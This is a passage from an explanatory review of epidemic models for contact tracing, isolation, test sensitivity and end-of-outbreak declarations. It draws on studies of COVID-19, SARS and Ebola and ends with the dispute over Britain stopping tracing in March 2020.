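where R0 is still the average over all cases. The left-hand side is the number of cases found for each one missed. With an R0 of 2.5 and equal infectiousness, health workers must find more than 1.5 cases for each one they miss, which is the 60% from before. If silent cases are half as infectious, the threshold drops to 43%, and for an R0 of 5 it drops from 80% to 67%. It can also rise. People with mild symptoms who keep going to work may infect more people than those who stay in bed, and if they infect twice as many, an R0 of 2.5 requires 75%. Thompson thought that mild cases might be easier to miss but also infect fewer people, and that the net effect on the risk was hard to predict.

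A health service that waits for people to report symptoms cannot find those who never have any. Davis and colleagues assumed in 2020 that 40% of people infected with COVID-19 never develop symptoms. If so, finding everyone with symptoms gives an f of 60%, exactly the threshold for an R0 of 2.5. In Hellewell and colleagues' simulation, the probability of containment fell even when only 10% of infections were without symptoms. *Using a household-structured branching process to analyse contact tracing* points out that people without symptoms also don't set off contact tracing unless somebody tests them, as some employers do with healthcare workers.

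Testing a whole population at once would not close this gap. Czuppon and colleagues estimate that one such round detects between 25% and 48% of potentially infectious people, partly because those infected in the last few days do not yet test positive. Regular random testing is more useful for detecting an outbreak early. At an R of 1.1, testing 0.13% of the population each day, or 1,300 people in a city of a million, would detect a typical cluster before it exceeded 30 cases.

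Health services rarely know f while an outbreak is growing, and the number of cases found so far is a poor guide to it. Jijón and colleagues assumed that doctors in Wuhan would eventually detect 15% of infections. In their simulations, doctors had detected only 5.3% by 19 January 2020, about 3,000 out of 63,000. This is because most infections in a fast-growing epidemic are recent, and many of the people whom doctors will later detect are not ill yet.

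Contact tracing can relax the limit, because tracers may reach a person whom nobody would otherwise have found. Bertoin (2022), in *A model for an epidemic with contact tracing and cluster isolation*, studied an extreme version. Each infectious person infects others at a rate γ, and a share p of these infections is traceable. Random testing finds each infectious person at a rate δ, and one positive result leads to the immediate isolation of everyone connected to that person by traceable infections. The epidemic is certain to end only if

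δ ≥ (1 − p)γ

Without tracing, testing would have to find people as fast as they infect others to contain an outbreak. If half of the infections are traceable, half that rate is enough. Traceable infections don't raise the required rate because each one adds a person to a group, and testing any member can lead to all the others. Bertoin calls this a toy model. It leaves out recovery and the days that real tracers need to reach people.

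### Tests that miss infected people

A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive. For COVID-19 tests in 2020, some estimates were as low as 65%. If a negative result ends a person's isolation, such a test caps f at 65% even if every infected person takes it.

Davis and colleagues simulated the effect of this on a tracing programme. In their model, tracers found 80% of contacts, who isolated immediately and took a test. The table gives the risk of a large outbreak starting from five undetected cases, where R is the reproduction number under physical distancing.

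| Policy, with a 65% sensitive test | R = 1.3 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate result, release if negative | 12.6% | 27.2% |
| Result after two days, release if negative | 5.4% | 20.4% |
| Immediate result, at least 7 days of isolation | 2.7% | 15.3% |
| Result after two days, at least 7 days of isolation | 1.9% | 13.1% |

Testing traced contacts immediately and releasing those who tested negative was worse than not testing, which carried a risk of 4.9% at an R of 1.3. Without a test, traced contacts would have stayed in isolation until they were no longer infectious, but with it, about a third of the infected ones were released early. Requiring at least seven days of isolation prevented most of this harm, and positive results still led tracers to the contacts of people without symptoms.

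Slower test results lowered the risk in this simulation because people were already isolated, and a wrong result did less damage if it arrived later. This differs from Kretzschmar and colleagues' model, where people isolate only once they test positive.

Davis and colleagues concluded that tracing could help to control COVID-19 if health services dealt with false negatives and if distancing kept R below 1.5. The limit on undetected cases suggests why tracing could help only at such a low R. When R was 1.3 and half of the people with symptoms reported them, the simulated programme found only 30.5% of cases, even with every contact reached within a day. Isolating that share immediately would be enough at an R of 1.3, where the threshold is 23%, but not at 1.5, where it is 33%. The comparison is rough, because most people with symptoms in the simulation stayed at home whether or not they reported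 them. A 95% sensitive test and universal reporting raised the share of cases found to 73.9%.

The peer-reviewed version, *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission* (Davis, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), was less optimistic. It estimated that a well-run programme would lower R by at most about 15%, which is enough to stop growth only if R is already below about 1.18. It also compared a test with 95% sensitivity that took two days with an instant test with 65% sensitivity, this time assuming that people isolated for seven days after a negative result. The slower test did slightly better. Both versions treat sensitivity as constant, but real tests miss more infections very early and very late in the illness.

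### When silence means that the outbreak is over

Towards the end of an outbreak, weeks may pass without a reported case, either because transmission has stopped or because it continues among people nobody has found. If a government declares the end too soon, health workers may leave while the disease is still spreading, but waiting too long prolongs restrictions on trade and travel unnecessarily. According to one model, South Korea probably waited longer than necessary to declare the end of its 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, but the model assumed that doctors had found every case.

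The World Health Organization's 42-day rule for Ebola allows for an incubation period (the time between infection and symptoms) of up to 21 days. Anyone infected by the last known patient should therefore fall ill in the first half of the 42 days. This works well if doctors would notice the next case. During the West African epidemic of 2013–2016, the organisation declared Liberia free of Ebola four times, and new cases appeared after each of the first three declarations.

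With a generation time of about 15 days, a hidden chain of transmission needs about three successive cases to last 42 days. Doctors would miss all three with a probability of roughly 22% (0.6³) if they detect 40% of cases, and roughly 1% if they detect 79%. The chance that the outbreak is continuing also depends on how likely such a chain is to have survived.

In *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations for Ebola*, Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019) simulated outbreaks in which each infected person either reported the illness or remained hidden, and hidden people were just as infectious. They counted how often any hidden infection was left after a given number of days without known cases. With perfect detection, the outbreak was over after 42 such days in more than 97% of simulations. With 40% detection, an estimate for Liberia, the figure was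 84%. At that rate, reaching 95% confidence would have taken 62 days, and 99% would have taken 88. To be 95% confident after 42 days, health services would need to detect at least 79% of cases.

Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, were much more sceptical of the rule. In most of their scenarios, confidence after 42 days that no further case would occur in the following months was below 46%. Some of these scenarios allowed even known past patients to keep infecting others. The result also depends heavily on R in the final phase, which they varied from 0.3 to 0.9. At an R of 0.6 and without superspreading, reaching 95% confidence took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms if isolation was perfect, and about 107 days if there was none. More uneven spread shortened the wait, because hidden chains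 of infection then die out sooner.

Djaafara and colleagues recommend counting from the day the last known patient fell ill, because under the present rule the count starts earlier if that patient dies quickly than if they recover slowly. Counting from the first symptoms also made the necessary wait less sensitive to the share of cases detected. They propose a preliminary declaration after 63 days, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance before the official end. The World Health Organization already recommends 90 days of enhanced surveillance after its own declaration. Some flare-ups of Ebola came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after an outbreak had supposedly ended, which supports keeping up surveillance for that long.

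Better detection of current cases would not have prevented all of these flare-ups. The virus can persist in survivors, and laboratories have found traces of it in semen up to 18 months after the first symptoms. Neither model includes infections from survivors. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava therefore also recommend monitoring survivors beyond the 42 days.

A fixed wait can also be too long. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* describes a recent shift towards calculating the probability that an outbreak is over separately for each outbreak. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* suggests that a wait of less than 42 days may have been enough for the 2017 Ebola outbreak in Likati, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because health workers had traced contacts intensively. But the same method put the probability that this outbreak was over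 at 96% immediately before the second case appeared. That may have been bad luck, or the model may have assumed the wrong pattern of transmission.

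## How contact tracing works and what limits it

In contact tracing, health workers start from a person known to be infected and look for people whom that person may have infected or caught the disease from. They can find infected people who do not yet have symptoms or never develop them. Tracing can therefore shorten the delay before isolation and raise the share of cases found.

### Following one infected person

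Suppose Ana infects Ben and Carla at a dinner, and Ben then infects Dan and Eva at work. Ben falls ill, tests positive and becomes the first case health workers know about.

In forward tracing, health workers ask whom Ben may have infected, and find Dan and Eva. In backward tracing, they ask who may have infected Ben, and find Ana. Quarantining Ana may prevent few infections, because she caught the disease before Ben and may no longer be very infectious. But she can name her other guests, including Carla. *Sideward contact tracing in an epidemic model with mixing groups* (Zhang and Favero, 2025) studies a more direct way to find Carla. In sideward tracing, health workers go straight to the event where Ben caught the disease and look for others who caught it there. This achieves nothing if the disease spreads only at meetings between two people.

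Tracers must also decide how far to follow a chain. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek, 2006) distinguishes single-step from iterative tracing. In single-step tracing, health workers quarantine Dan, Eva and Ana, but ask each of them for contacts only if that person develops symptoms. In iterative tracing, health workers test all three immediately, ask those who test positive for their contacts, and repeat this until they find no more infected people. This requires a test that works before symptoms begin. Vietnam took a similar approach by also quarantining the contacts of some COVID-19 contacts, which *Using a household-structured branching process to analyse contact tracing* calls two-step tracing.

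### Uneven spread and backward tracing

If every case were equally likely to infect others, tracing backwards would lead to no more people than tracing forwards. For example, if Ana infected Ben, R is 2.5 and the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, Ben infects 2.5 people on average, and Ana infects an average of 2.5 people besides Ben.

When spread is uneven, Ana, who infected Ben, has probably infected many other people too. If health workers find a case at random, the infector is twenty times as likely to be a given person who infected twenty people as a given person who infected one. If the number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k, which is smaller when spread is more uneven, Ana infects an average of R(1 + 1/k) people besides Ben.

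| Spread of infections over cases | People Ben infects | People Ana infects besides Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All cases alike (Poisson) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| k = 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| k = 0.16 | 2.5 | 18 |

These averages are upper limits on what tracers can find, and finding people is useful only if they can still infect others. Everyone infected at Ana's dinner has had the disease as long as Ben has. By the time Ben gets his test result and Ana names her guests, Carla may already have infected most of the people she will ever infect.

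Backward tracing also requires people to remember further back. COVID-19 symptoms begin about five days after infection on average, but sometimes take up to two weeks. British tracers in 2020 asked only about contacts from the two days before symptoms, so they would usually have missed the source of the infection.

*The feasibility of targeted test-trace-isolate for the control of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, by Bradshaw, Huggins and colleagues, reports that their earlier model and one by Endo and colleagues both found that backward tracing could make tracing programmes dramatically more effective. The paper uses a branching process to model the more infectious variants of early 2021, and compares asking cases about their contacts in the two days before symptoms with asking about six days. With the two-day window, lowering R by at least 0.1 beyond what isolation achieved required about 60–70% of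 cases to share their contacts and tracers to reach 60–70% of the contacts they sought. With the six-day window, about 45–55% of each was enough. Since a contact must be both shared and reached, these thresholds correspond to reaching roughly 42% of infected contacts with the two-day window and 25% with the six-day window. When both shares were 85%, tracing lowered R by more than 0.2 with the two-day window in many scenarios, and by more than 0.35 with the six-day window.

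They calculate that cutting R by even 0.1 prevents about 40% of the cases that one case would lead to over ten generations, or roughly two months. That could allow more time for vaccination, but it would contain the outbreak only if R was already close to 1.

### The share of contacts that tracers must find

A short calculation gives the share of infected contacts that tracers must find to contain an outbreak. Suppose that a traced case infects a people on average and an untraced case infects b, and that every newly infected person has the same chance ρ of being traced. The average over all cases is

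R = ρa + (1 − ρ)b

If b is above 1 and a is below 1, R falls below 1 when

ρ > (b − 1)/(b − a)

In the imaginary disease from the section on delays, people infect 0.25 others a day from day 3 to day 13 and develop symptoms on day 5. If tracers quarantine a contact on day 4.5, that person has infected 0.375 others, so a = 0.375. An untraced person who isolates four days after falling ill has infected 1.5 others, so b = 1.5. Tracers must therefore find more than 0.5/1.125, or 44%, of infected contacts.

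If untraced people wait seven days after falling ill, b is 2.25 and the threshold rises to 67%. These values of b are illustrative and do not come from data on a real disease. The table shows how the threshold changes with the delay.

| Delay from symptoms to isolation of untraced cases | b | Traced fraction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 days | 1.25 | 29% |
| 4 days | 1.5 | 44% |
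| 5 days | 1.75 | 55% |
| 6 days | 2.0 | 62% |
| 7 days | 2.25 | 67% |

The table understates the effect of slow isolation because it keeps a at 0.375 throughout. Health workers usually cannot start looking for Dan and Eva until they have found Ben. Suppose tracing a contact takes 1.25 days. If Ben isolates on day 9, the people he has infected will on average infect 0.375 others before they enter quarantine, as the table assumes. If he isolates on day 12, some of them will have had the disease for more than a week, so the average rises to 0.73 and the threshold rises from 67% to 82%. Once a reaches 1, R stays at 1 or above even if health workers trace every contact.

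### Tracing depends on finding the infector

The traced fraction in this formula is a share of all infected people. It can be much lower than the share of contacts that tracers reach after an interview, because infected people whom health workers never find are not interviewed about their contacts.

Suppose that R0 is 2.5 and that health workers find half of all cases from their symptoms, after those people have infected 1.25 others each. Tracers then reach 80% of the people infected by these cases, before they infect anyone. Isolation and tracing are not independent, because tracers can't reach people infected by cases that nobody found. If we assumed that every infected person had an 80% chance of being traced, we would wrongly conclude that the outbreak would soon end. The average untraced case infects 1.875 people, so we would calculate R as a fifth of that, or about 0.38.

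The outbreak would grow, because each untraced case would lead to an average of 1.375 more untraced cases. Half of untraced cases go undetected. They infect 2.5 people each, and forward tracing finds none of those people. The other half are detected and infect 1.25 people each, of whom tracers miss 0.25 on average. Tracers reach only 27% of all infected people, and even if they found every contact of every known case, R would still be 1.25.

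Treating the two measures as independent therefore overstates what tracing achieves. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, citing Fraser and colleagues, describes this link between diagnosis and tracing as one of the main difficulties for models that do not follow individuals. Its equations calculate a person's chance of being traced from the chance that tracers have found the infector. The condition for control is still θ < 1/R0, but θ now counts transmission before symptoms or tracing lead to isolation.

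The same paper applied these equations to forward tracing of COVID-19 with an R0 of 2.5. Even if tracers found every contact, health workers had to diagnose people within about two and a half days of their first symptoms to control the epidemic. If tracers asked only about the last two days before detection, they had to find at least 80% of contacts. If they asked about the last five days, they had to find at least 50%. The model assumes that tracing takes no time, so real programmes would have to do better than these thresholds.

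### When tracing adds most to isolation

Klinkenberg and colleagues modelled the whole tree of infections, including backward tracing, to find what share of contacts health workers must trace when people with symptoms already isolate. They found that this share can be higher or lower than the natural guess of 1 − 1/b, depending on the timing of the disease. That guess is the threshold given above for when tracers quarantine every traced person before they infect anyone (a = 0). It is 33% if untraced people infect 1.5 others before isolation, and 67% if they infect 3.

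| Disease | Average time from infection to detection | Time from infection to infectiousness | Traced share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 19 days | 15 days | About 1 − 1/b |
| SARS | 7.5 days | 5 days | Less than 1 − 1/b |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 9 days | 3 days | More than 1 − 1/b |
| Influenza | 5 days | Half a day | More than 1 − 1/b |

With smallpox, tracers have about two weeks to reach contacts before they become infectious, so almost none of the people they trace infect anyone else. With influenza, most contacts have already begun to infect others by the time tracers learn about them. Foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, falls between the two. Health services trace farms instead of people and cull the animals on the farms they trace.

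SARS requires less tracing than the simple formula suggests because the time to detection varies widely. Some patients fall ill and isolate before they infect anyone, while a few remain undetected for a long time and infect many people. Some of those people fall ill quickly and lead tracers back to the person who infected them. Backward tracing thus adds to forward tracing by stopping some of the most important spreaders. This does not make late detection desirable, because it also raises b.

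The diseases also differ in how much tracing delay they allow. When b is 1.5, SARS tracers can take up to about three days and still need to find less than a third of contacts. Smallpox tracing can take more than a week with little loss of effectiveness, but it quickly becomes ineffective when it takes much longer than about 11 days. Influenza tracing fails if it takes even half a day. These results fit the historical record, in which tracing helped control smallpox and SARS but not the British foot-and-mouth epidemic. However, the threshold for foot-and-mouth disease is very sensitive to the assumed timing of infectiousness and detection, so a small error in those estimates could change the conclusion.

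Iterative tracing makes a considerable difference mainly when single-step tracing is close to failing. It gives tracers one or two more days for smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease, but for influenza the improvement is probably still too small to control an outbreak.

All these thresholds assume that people infect nobody after isolation or quarantine begins. If isolated patients still infect 0.3 people each in the community, tracing must reduce infections before isolation to 0.7 per case instead of 1.

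### Tracing delays and the probability of extinction

A threshold shows whether an outbreak is certain to end, but not how likely it is to end otherwise. *Stochastic epidemic models featuring contact tracing with delays* (Ball, Knock and O'Neill, 2015) calculates this probability for forward tracing. In the simulations tabulated here, health workers interview 80% of infected people when their infectious period ends or when tracers reach them. Those people name everyone they infected, and tracers reach each contact after a random delay. The table gives delays as multiples of the average infectious period. Its last row gives the extinction probability without tracing, which is 1/R0 in this model.

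| Average tracing delay | R0 = 1.5, with a latent period | R0 = 1.5, no latent period | R0 = 2.5, no latent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| No tracing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

At an R0 of 2.5, a delay of half an infectious period removes almost three quarters of the benefit of tracing. The loss matters even more when an outbreak starts from several cases. With five initial cases, the probability that all chains of transmission end is 39% with immediate tracing, 4% with this delay and 1% without tracing. A latent period, during which infected people cannot yet infect others, gives tracers more time. In the table, the latent period lasts as long as the infectious period on average, and a delay of the same length does no visible harm at an R0 of 1.5.

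Fast spread can also defeat tracing, even when infected people name all their contacts. Ball and colleagues show that, if R0 is high enough, a chain of infection can keep growing because each person infects others before the tracers arrive. For the same average delay, control is easier if the delays vary a lot, because tracers reach more people very early, and further delay does no more harm once a contact's infectious period has ended.

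### How much tracing can make up for missed cases

*A branching process with contact tracing* (Barlow, 2022) derives an exact condition for extinction when tracing is iterative and works in both directions. The model counts time in generations. Health workers detect each infected person with a fixed probability after a set number of generations. They can then immediately follow a share ρ of the links between infectors and the people they infect.

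In Bertoin's model, detecting one case leads to the isolation of its whole cluster, meaning everyone connected to that case by traceable links. By then, the cluster may have started new ones through untraceable links. The outbreak is certain to end only if each cluster starts no more than one new cluster on average.

If health workers eventually detect every case, but only d generations after infection, the condition is

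R0(1 − ρ)[1 + R0ρ + … + (R0ρ)^(d−1)] ≤ 1

At an R0 of 2.5, health workers must be able to follow 60% of links to contain an outbreak if detection takes one generation, 87% if it takes two and 96% if it takes three. The requirement rises because a cluster keeps growing until it is detected, and each new member can start other clusters. If a generation lasts five days, as is often assumed for COVID-19, a five-day delay in detection raises the requirement from 60% to 87%.

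Barlow's condition also shows how much tracing can make up for missed cases. Suppose health workers detect some cases directly, immediately after infection, and can find the rest only through tracing. When R0 is 2.5 and there is no tracing, they must detect 60% of cases to contain the outbreak. If infections follow a Poisson distribution, detecting 50% directly is enough when they can follow about 44% of links, and detecting 40% is enough when they can follow about 61%. If they could follow every link, any chance of direct detection above zero would be enough, because the first case they found would lead to all the others.

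This is much more favourable than the earlier example, in which half of cases remained undetected and forward tracing could not bring R below 1 even if tracers reached every contact of a known case. In Barlow's model, tracers can find an undetected person through anyone that person infected. But the result depends on perfect tests and on following long chains without delay, so it is an upper limit on what a real programme could achieve.

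### Forgotten contacts and refusal to quarantine

People cannot name a stranger who stood next to them on a train, and they may hide or forget other contacts. *Using a household-structured branching process to analyse contact tracing* simulated the effect of forgetting on COVID-19 tracing in Britain. When people remembered all their contacts, the epidemic grew more slowly the further back tracers asked, up to about eight to ten days before symptoms. When the chance of remembering a contact fell by 10% with each passing day, almost all of this gain disappeared.

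Under that assumption, people remember fewer than half of their contacts after a week. Forgetting is especially harmful to backward tracing because it can happen at two steps. Ben has to remember having dinner with Ana, and by the time tracers reach Ana, she has to remember her guests from the same evening. The 10% rate is based on contact tracers' experience, as there was little evidence to measure it. A phone app's record does not depend on memory, and the simulated gain from tracing further back was larger when half of the population used an app.

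Finding contacts also achieves little if they refuse to quarantine. In the household study, the growth rate without any intervention was 0.22 a day, with cases doubling about every three days. Raising the share of traced households that agreed to quarantine by ten percentage points reduced the growth rate by about 0.010 a day, while raising the share of contacts traced by the same amount reduced it by only about 0.006. A health service might therefore gain more from paying people who quarantine than from hiring more tracers, though the study did not compare the costs.

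Leaving quarantine early had no clear effect in the model. At most half of the modelled households were inclined to leave early, and each person in them had at most a 5% chance of leaving on any day, so this result may not hold where compliance is worse. Refusal also removed nearly all of the benefit of two-step tracing, possibly because people who enter quarantine earlier lose patience just as they become most infectious.

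Tracing can still reduce transmission when cooperation is poor. In Bradshaw and colleagues' model, tracing with the six-day window lowered R by about 0.1 even when only half of cases shared their contacts, tracers succeeded half the time and half of people complied with isolation.

### Households

The people who live with a case are among the most likely to catch the disease and are the easiest to name. Klinkenberg and colleagues suggest quarantining whole households as a relatively simple way to raise the share of contacts traced for diseases such as influenza. The gain depends on how much transmission happens at home.

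The British simulation compared individual tracing with household tracing. Under individual tracing, health workers ask only the known case for contacts, and only those contacts have to quarantine. Under household tracing, they ask for the contacts of everyone who lives with the case, and each contact's whole household has to quarantine. Household tracing reaches people whom an infected household member has already met, even if that member does not have symptoms yet.

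When both policies started only after a positive test, individual tracing reduced the growth rate by only about 0.02 a day. Under household tracing, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of contacts traced slowed growth about twice as much as under individual tracing. Larger households benefit particularly because they have more people whose symptoms can reveal the infection, although their members also tend to have more contacts outside the home.

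Quarantine at home does not stop infections within the household. Household tracing also confines many more people, most of whom may not have the disease. In these simulations, no tracing strategy stopped the epidemic from growing again unless people also practiced physical distancing, keeping their contacts outside the home at least about 40% below pre-pandemic levels.

### When the workload exceeds the tracers' capacity

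Tracers looking for infected contacts also trace people who are not infected. If tracers ask people to name everyone they spoke to instead of only those they sat with, the tracers find more infected contacts but spend more time on uninfected ones. Klinkenberg and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both the share of infected people whom tracers find and the share of traced people who turn out to be infected.

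The work of tracing grows with the number of cases, but the number of tracers usually does not. Consider the imaginary disease again, with a = 0.375 and b = 1.5. Suppose tracers aim to reach 80% of infected contacts but can handle at most 100 per generation. With up to 125 new infections per generation, they meet that target and R is 0.6. With 225, they reach 44% and R is 1. With 450, they reach 22% and R is 1.25. The team can end an outbreak that is still below 225 infections per generation, but above that, each generation is larger than the last and the tracers reach a smaller share of it.

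*A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* simulated contact tracing with an R0 of 1.5 and a limit on how many contacts health workers could trace at a time. When health workers diagnosed 60% of infected people two days after their first symptoms, tracing kept the epidemic shrinking. During a 30-day pause in tracing, cases rose but stayed within the tracers' capacity, and the epidemic began to shrink again after tracing resumed. After a 50-day pause, there were too many cases to trace, and the epidemic continued to grow even after tracing resumed. When health workers diagnosed only 50% of infected people, the epidemic grew even before the pause and would eventually have exceeded the tracers' capacity without it.

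How long tracing can safely be interrupted depends on the initial number of cases, how fast they grow and how many tracers are available, so the 30 and 50 days do not apply to other outbreaks. But the simulation illustrates a danger in moving tracers away from places with few cases. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly argued that tracers should concentrate on new COVID-19 variants while they were rare. In early 2021, ordinary cases had overwhelmed many tracing programmes, but most countries still had more tracers than cases of the new variants.

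## The 2020 simulation of COVID-19 containment

By 5 February 2020, health authorities had confirmed more than 24,550 cases of COVID-19, only about 190 of them outside China. Countries with a few imported cases could still try to end every chain of transmission. Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues simulated whether isolation and contact tracing would be enough in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (2020). They simulated many outbreaks with a branching process model that combines delays, missed cases and tracing, and counted how many ended.

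### How the simulation works

Each simulated outbreak starts with 5, 20 or 40 infected people. The program then takes these steps:

1. Draw an incubation period for each case, 5.8 days on average, and a delay between first symptoms and isolation.
2. Draw the number of people the case could infect, from a negative binomial distribution with mean R0 and dispersion k = 0.16, the value for SARS.
3. Give each of these potential infections a date. The dates cluster around the infector's first symptoms, and a fixed share of them fall earlier.
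4. Cancel every infection dated after the infector's isolation.
5. Decide for each remaining infection whether tracers find the new case, which happens with probability ρ. People whom tracers find isolate at their first symptoms, and the others only after a further delay.
6. Repeat the steps for the new cases.

Suppose Ana falls ill on day 6 and isolates on day 9, and the program assigns her three potential infections, on days 5, 7 and 11. Her isolation prevents the third. Tracers find Ben, whom she infected on day 5, but miss Carla, whom she infected on day 7. If both fall ill six days after infection, Ben isolates as soon as he falls ill, on day 11, but Carla falls ill on day 13 and doesn't isolate until day 16. In those three days she may cause infections that tracing her would have prevented.

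Tracers learn about Ben only when Ana isolates. If she had waited until day 12, Ben would have isolated a day after his first symptoms. In some scenarios, 10% of infected people never develop symptoms. These people never isolate, and tracers miss them and everyone they infect. The people they infect can still isolate later if they develop symptoms.

An outbreak counts as controlled if it stays below 5,000 cases and causes no new infections between weeks 12 and 16. The team ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario, using the values in this table.

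| Input | Baseline | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cases | 20 | 5, 40 |
| R0 | 2.5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Median delay from symptoms to isolation | 3.4 days, from late in the 2003 SARS epidemic | 8.1 days, from early in the Wuhan outbreak |
| Transmission before symptoms | 15% | Under 1%, 30% |
| Infections without symptoms | None | 10% |
| Infected contacts traced | 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points | |

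Several of the model's assumptions favour containment. It assumes that isolation stops all further transmission, that everyone with symptoms eventually comes to the attention of health workers, and that tracers can handle any number of contacts. Another important assumption, that there is no quarantine, makes containment harder because even traced contacts stay in the community until symptoms begin. Hellewell and colleagues left quarantine out because it takes considerable resources and few countries were using it for all contacts.

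In the baseline scenario, the dates in the third step imply that the average infection happens about a day and a half after the infector's first symptoms, and about 95% happen within four days of them. The short delay of 3.4 days therefore prevents only about a fifth of the infections an untraced person would cause, reducing the average from 2.5 to about 2.0. The long delay prevents about 3%. If a person isolates at the first symptoms, the average falls to about 0.4. Most of the reduction in R therefore has to come from tracing.

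### How often the outbreaks ended

In the baseline scenario, tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of outbreaks. Without any response, the chains of transmission from 20 cases would all die out only about 1% of the time, so almost all of the control is due to isolation and tracing. From the averages above, R is roughly 0.7.

With the long delay, the same tracing controlled only 31% of outbreaks. Untraced people infected almost as many others as they would have without isolation. Tracing also became less useful, because a typical contact fell ill about a week after the infector did, but the infector isolated only after eight days or more. Many contacts had therefore been ill for some time before tracers learned about them.

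If 10% of infected people had no symptoms, 37% of outbreaks ended. Each person without symptoms infects 2.5 others, none of whom tracers can find, and most of those people infect about two others before they isolate. Applying the model's rules to these steps gives an R of roughly 1.15, up from 0.7 when everyone develops symptoms. Far fewer outbreaks end because R is now above 1.

Each of these figures comes from changing one assumption, and outbreaks are harder to control when several unfavorable assumptions are combined. Hellewell and colleagues report that when 10% of infections were silent and 30% of transmission occurred before symptoms began, tracing every contact controlled only about 30% of outbreaks.

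R0 also made a large difference. With an R0 of 1.5, tracing fewer than half of contacts controlled the majority of outbreaks in most scenarios. An R0 of 2.5 required tracing more than 70% of contacts, and an R0 of 3.5 more than 90%. In one set of runs with the other baseline values, 100%, 87% and 40% of outbreaks were controlled for the three values of R0. The appendix does not give the level of tracing for these runs, but the 87% is consistent with 80% tracing, for which the figure was 89%, because chance can move a figure based on 1,000 runs by about two points.

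With five initial cases, more than 40% of outbreaks ended without any contact tracing, mostly by chance. At an R of 2.5 and a k of 0.16, the chains from five cases all die out about 32% of the time with no response, and isolation after the short delay raises this to about 40%. With 40 initial cases, outbreaks almost never die out by chance, and tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of them. With 40 initial cases and an R0 of 2.5 or higher, control was potentially feasible only when less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms.

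Uneven spread made outbreaks easier to contain. When the team repeated the simulations with more even spread (a k of 2, similar to influenza), the probability of control fell at every value of R0. With an R0 of 3.5 and 30% of transmission before symptoms, none of the outbreaks with this k ended within the time limit, even when tracers found every contact.

The team also estimated how much work containment would take. In many scenarios, between 25 and 100 people fell ill in the busiest week of an outbreak that was eventually controlled. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, each case named between 6 and 20 contacts. With 100 cases and 20 contacts per case, tracers would have to find 2,000 people in a week. Better tracing did not always lower the weekly peak among controlled outbreaks, because it also brought larger outbreaks under control, which were then included in the comparison.

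### Three conclusions from the same results

The preprint and published versions of the paper contain conflicting summaries of whether tracing works. The preprint's abstract says that isolation and tracing alone were unlikely to control a new outbreak within three months in most scenarios. The published abstract says that in most scenarios, highly effective tracing and isolation "is enough to control a new outbreak". However, the discussion sections of both versions say that these measures are insufficient on their own in most plausible scenarios. The main results, 89%, 31% and 37%, are the same in both versions.

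The two statements are strictly compatible, because the published abstract is about highly effective tracing, while the discussion also covers programmes that miss many contacts. But the discussion fits the results better. With 80% of contacts traced, a longer delay or a small share of silent infections was enough to make control unlikely, and an R0 of 3.5 seems to have been enough too.

"Most scenarios" is also a weak basis for a conclusion, because the team chose which combinations of values to simulate, and those combinations are not equally likely. Adding several scenarios with an R0 of 1.2 would have made tracing look more successful without any new evidence about the disease.

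Later researchers interpreted the paper differently. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* summarises it as finding that tracing and isolation alone would be insufficient in most plausible outbreaks. *Feasibility study of mitigation and suppression strategies for controlling COVID-19 outbreaks* treats it as proof that highly effective tracing can control an outbreak within three months. On that basis, the study assumed a very low contact rate in its own model of London and Wuhan. Its simulated outbreaks ended after little more than 40 infections, but this result follows from the assumed rate and does not independently confirm it.

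### The dispute over the British decision to stop tracing

On 12 March 2020, the British government stopped testing and tracing people with COVID-19 in the community. Seven weeks later, *On the fallibility of simulation models in informing pandemic responses* (Gurdasani and Ziauddeen, 2020) described the simulation as part of the scientific evidence informing the government's response, and the decision as consistent with the simulation study's conclusion that tracing and isolation were insufficient.

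Their main criticism was that the paper had considered only two delays. By then, several companies and laboratories had developed tests that gave a result in under four hours, and South Korea and Singapore could soon test people and report results within a day. Gurdasani and Ziauddeen ran the original code with a median delay of one day. The probability of control then rose above 80% if tracers found only 30% to 60% of contacts, with the share needed depending on how much transmission happened before symptoms.

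Gurdasani and Ziauddeen also pointed to South Korea, which had reported 66 deaths by 12 March, while Italy had reported 827, although both countries had recorded their tenth death 16 days earlier. They noted that Japan, Taiwan and Singapore, which had also had far fewer deaths than most European countries, had all adopted testing, isolation and tracing early.

Hellewell, Funk and Eggo (2020), three of the model's developers, replied under the same title. They firmly denied that they had recommended abandoning contact tracing. Their critics had left out the end of the paper's conclusion, which says that tracing could still make an outbreak smaller or help control it over a longer period. The paper also drew no conclusions about mass testing.

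They agreed that the delay from symptoms to isolation was crucial, but defended the values they had chosen for it. A study in Shenzhen had found an average of 4.6 days, and local cases in Singapore averaged 3 days at the end of February. They conceded that other assumptions had been too favourable to containment. Their assumption that 15% of transmission occurred before symptoms was "optimistic", since one new estimate was around 45%, and newer studies suggested that more than 10% of infections were silent.

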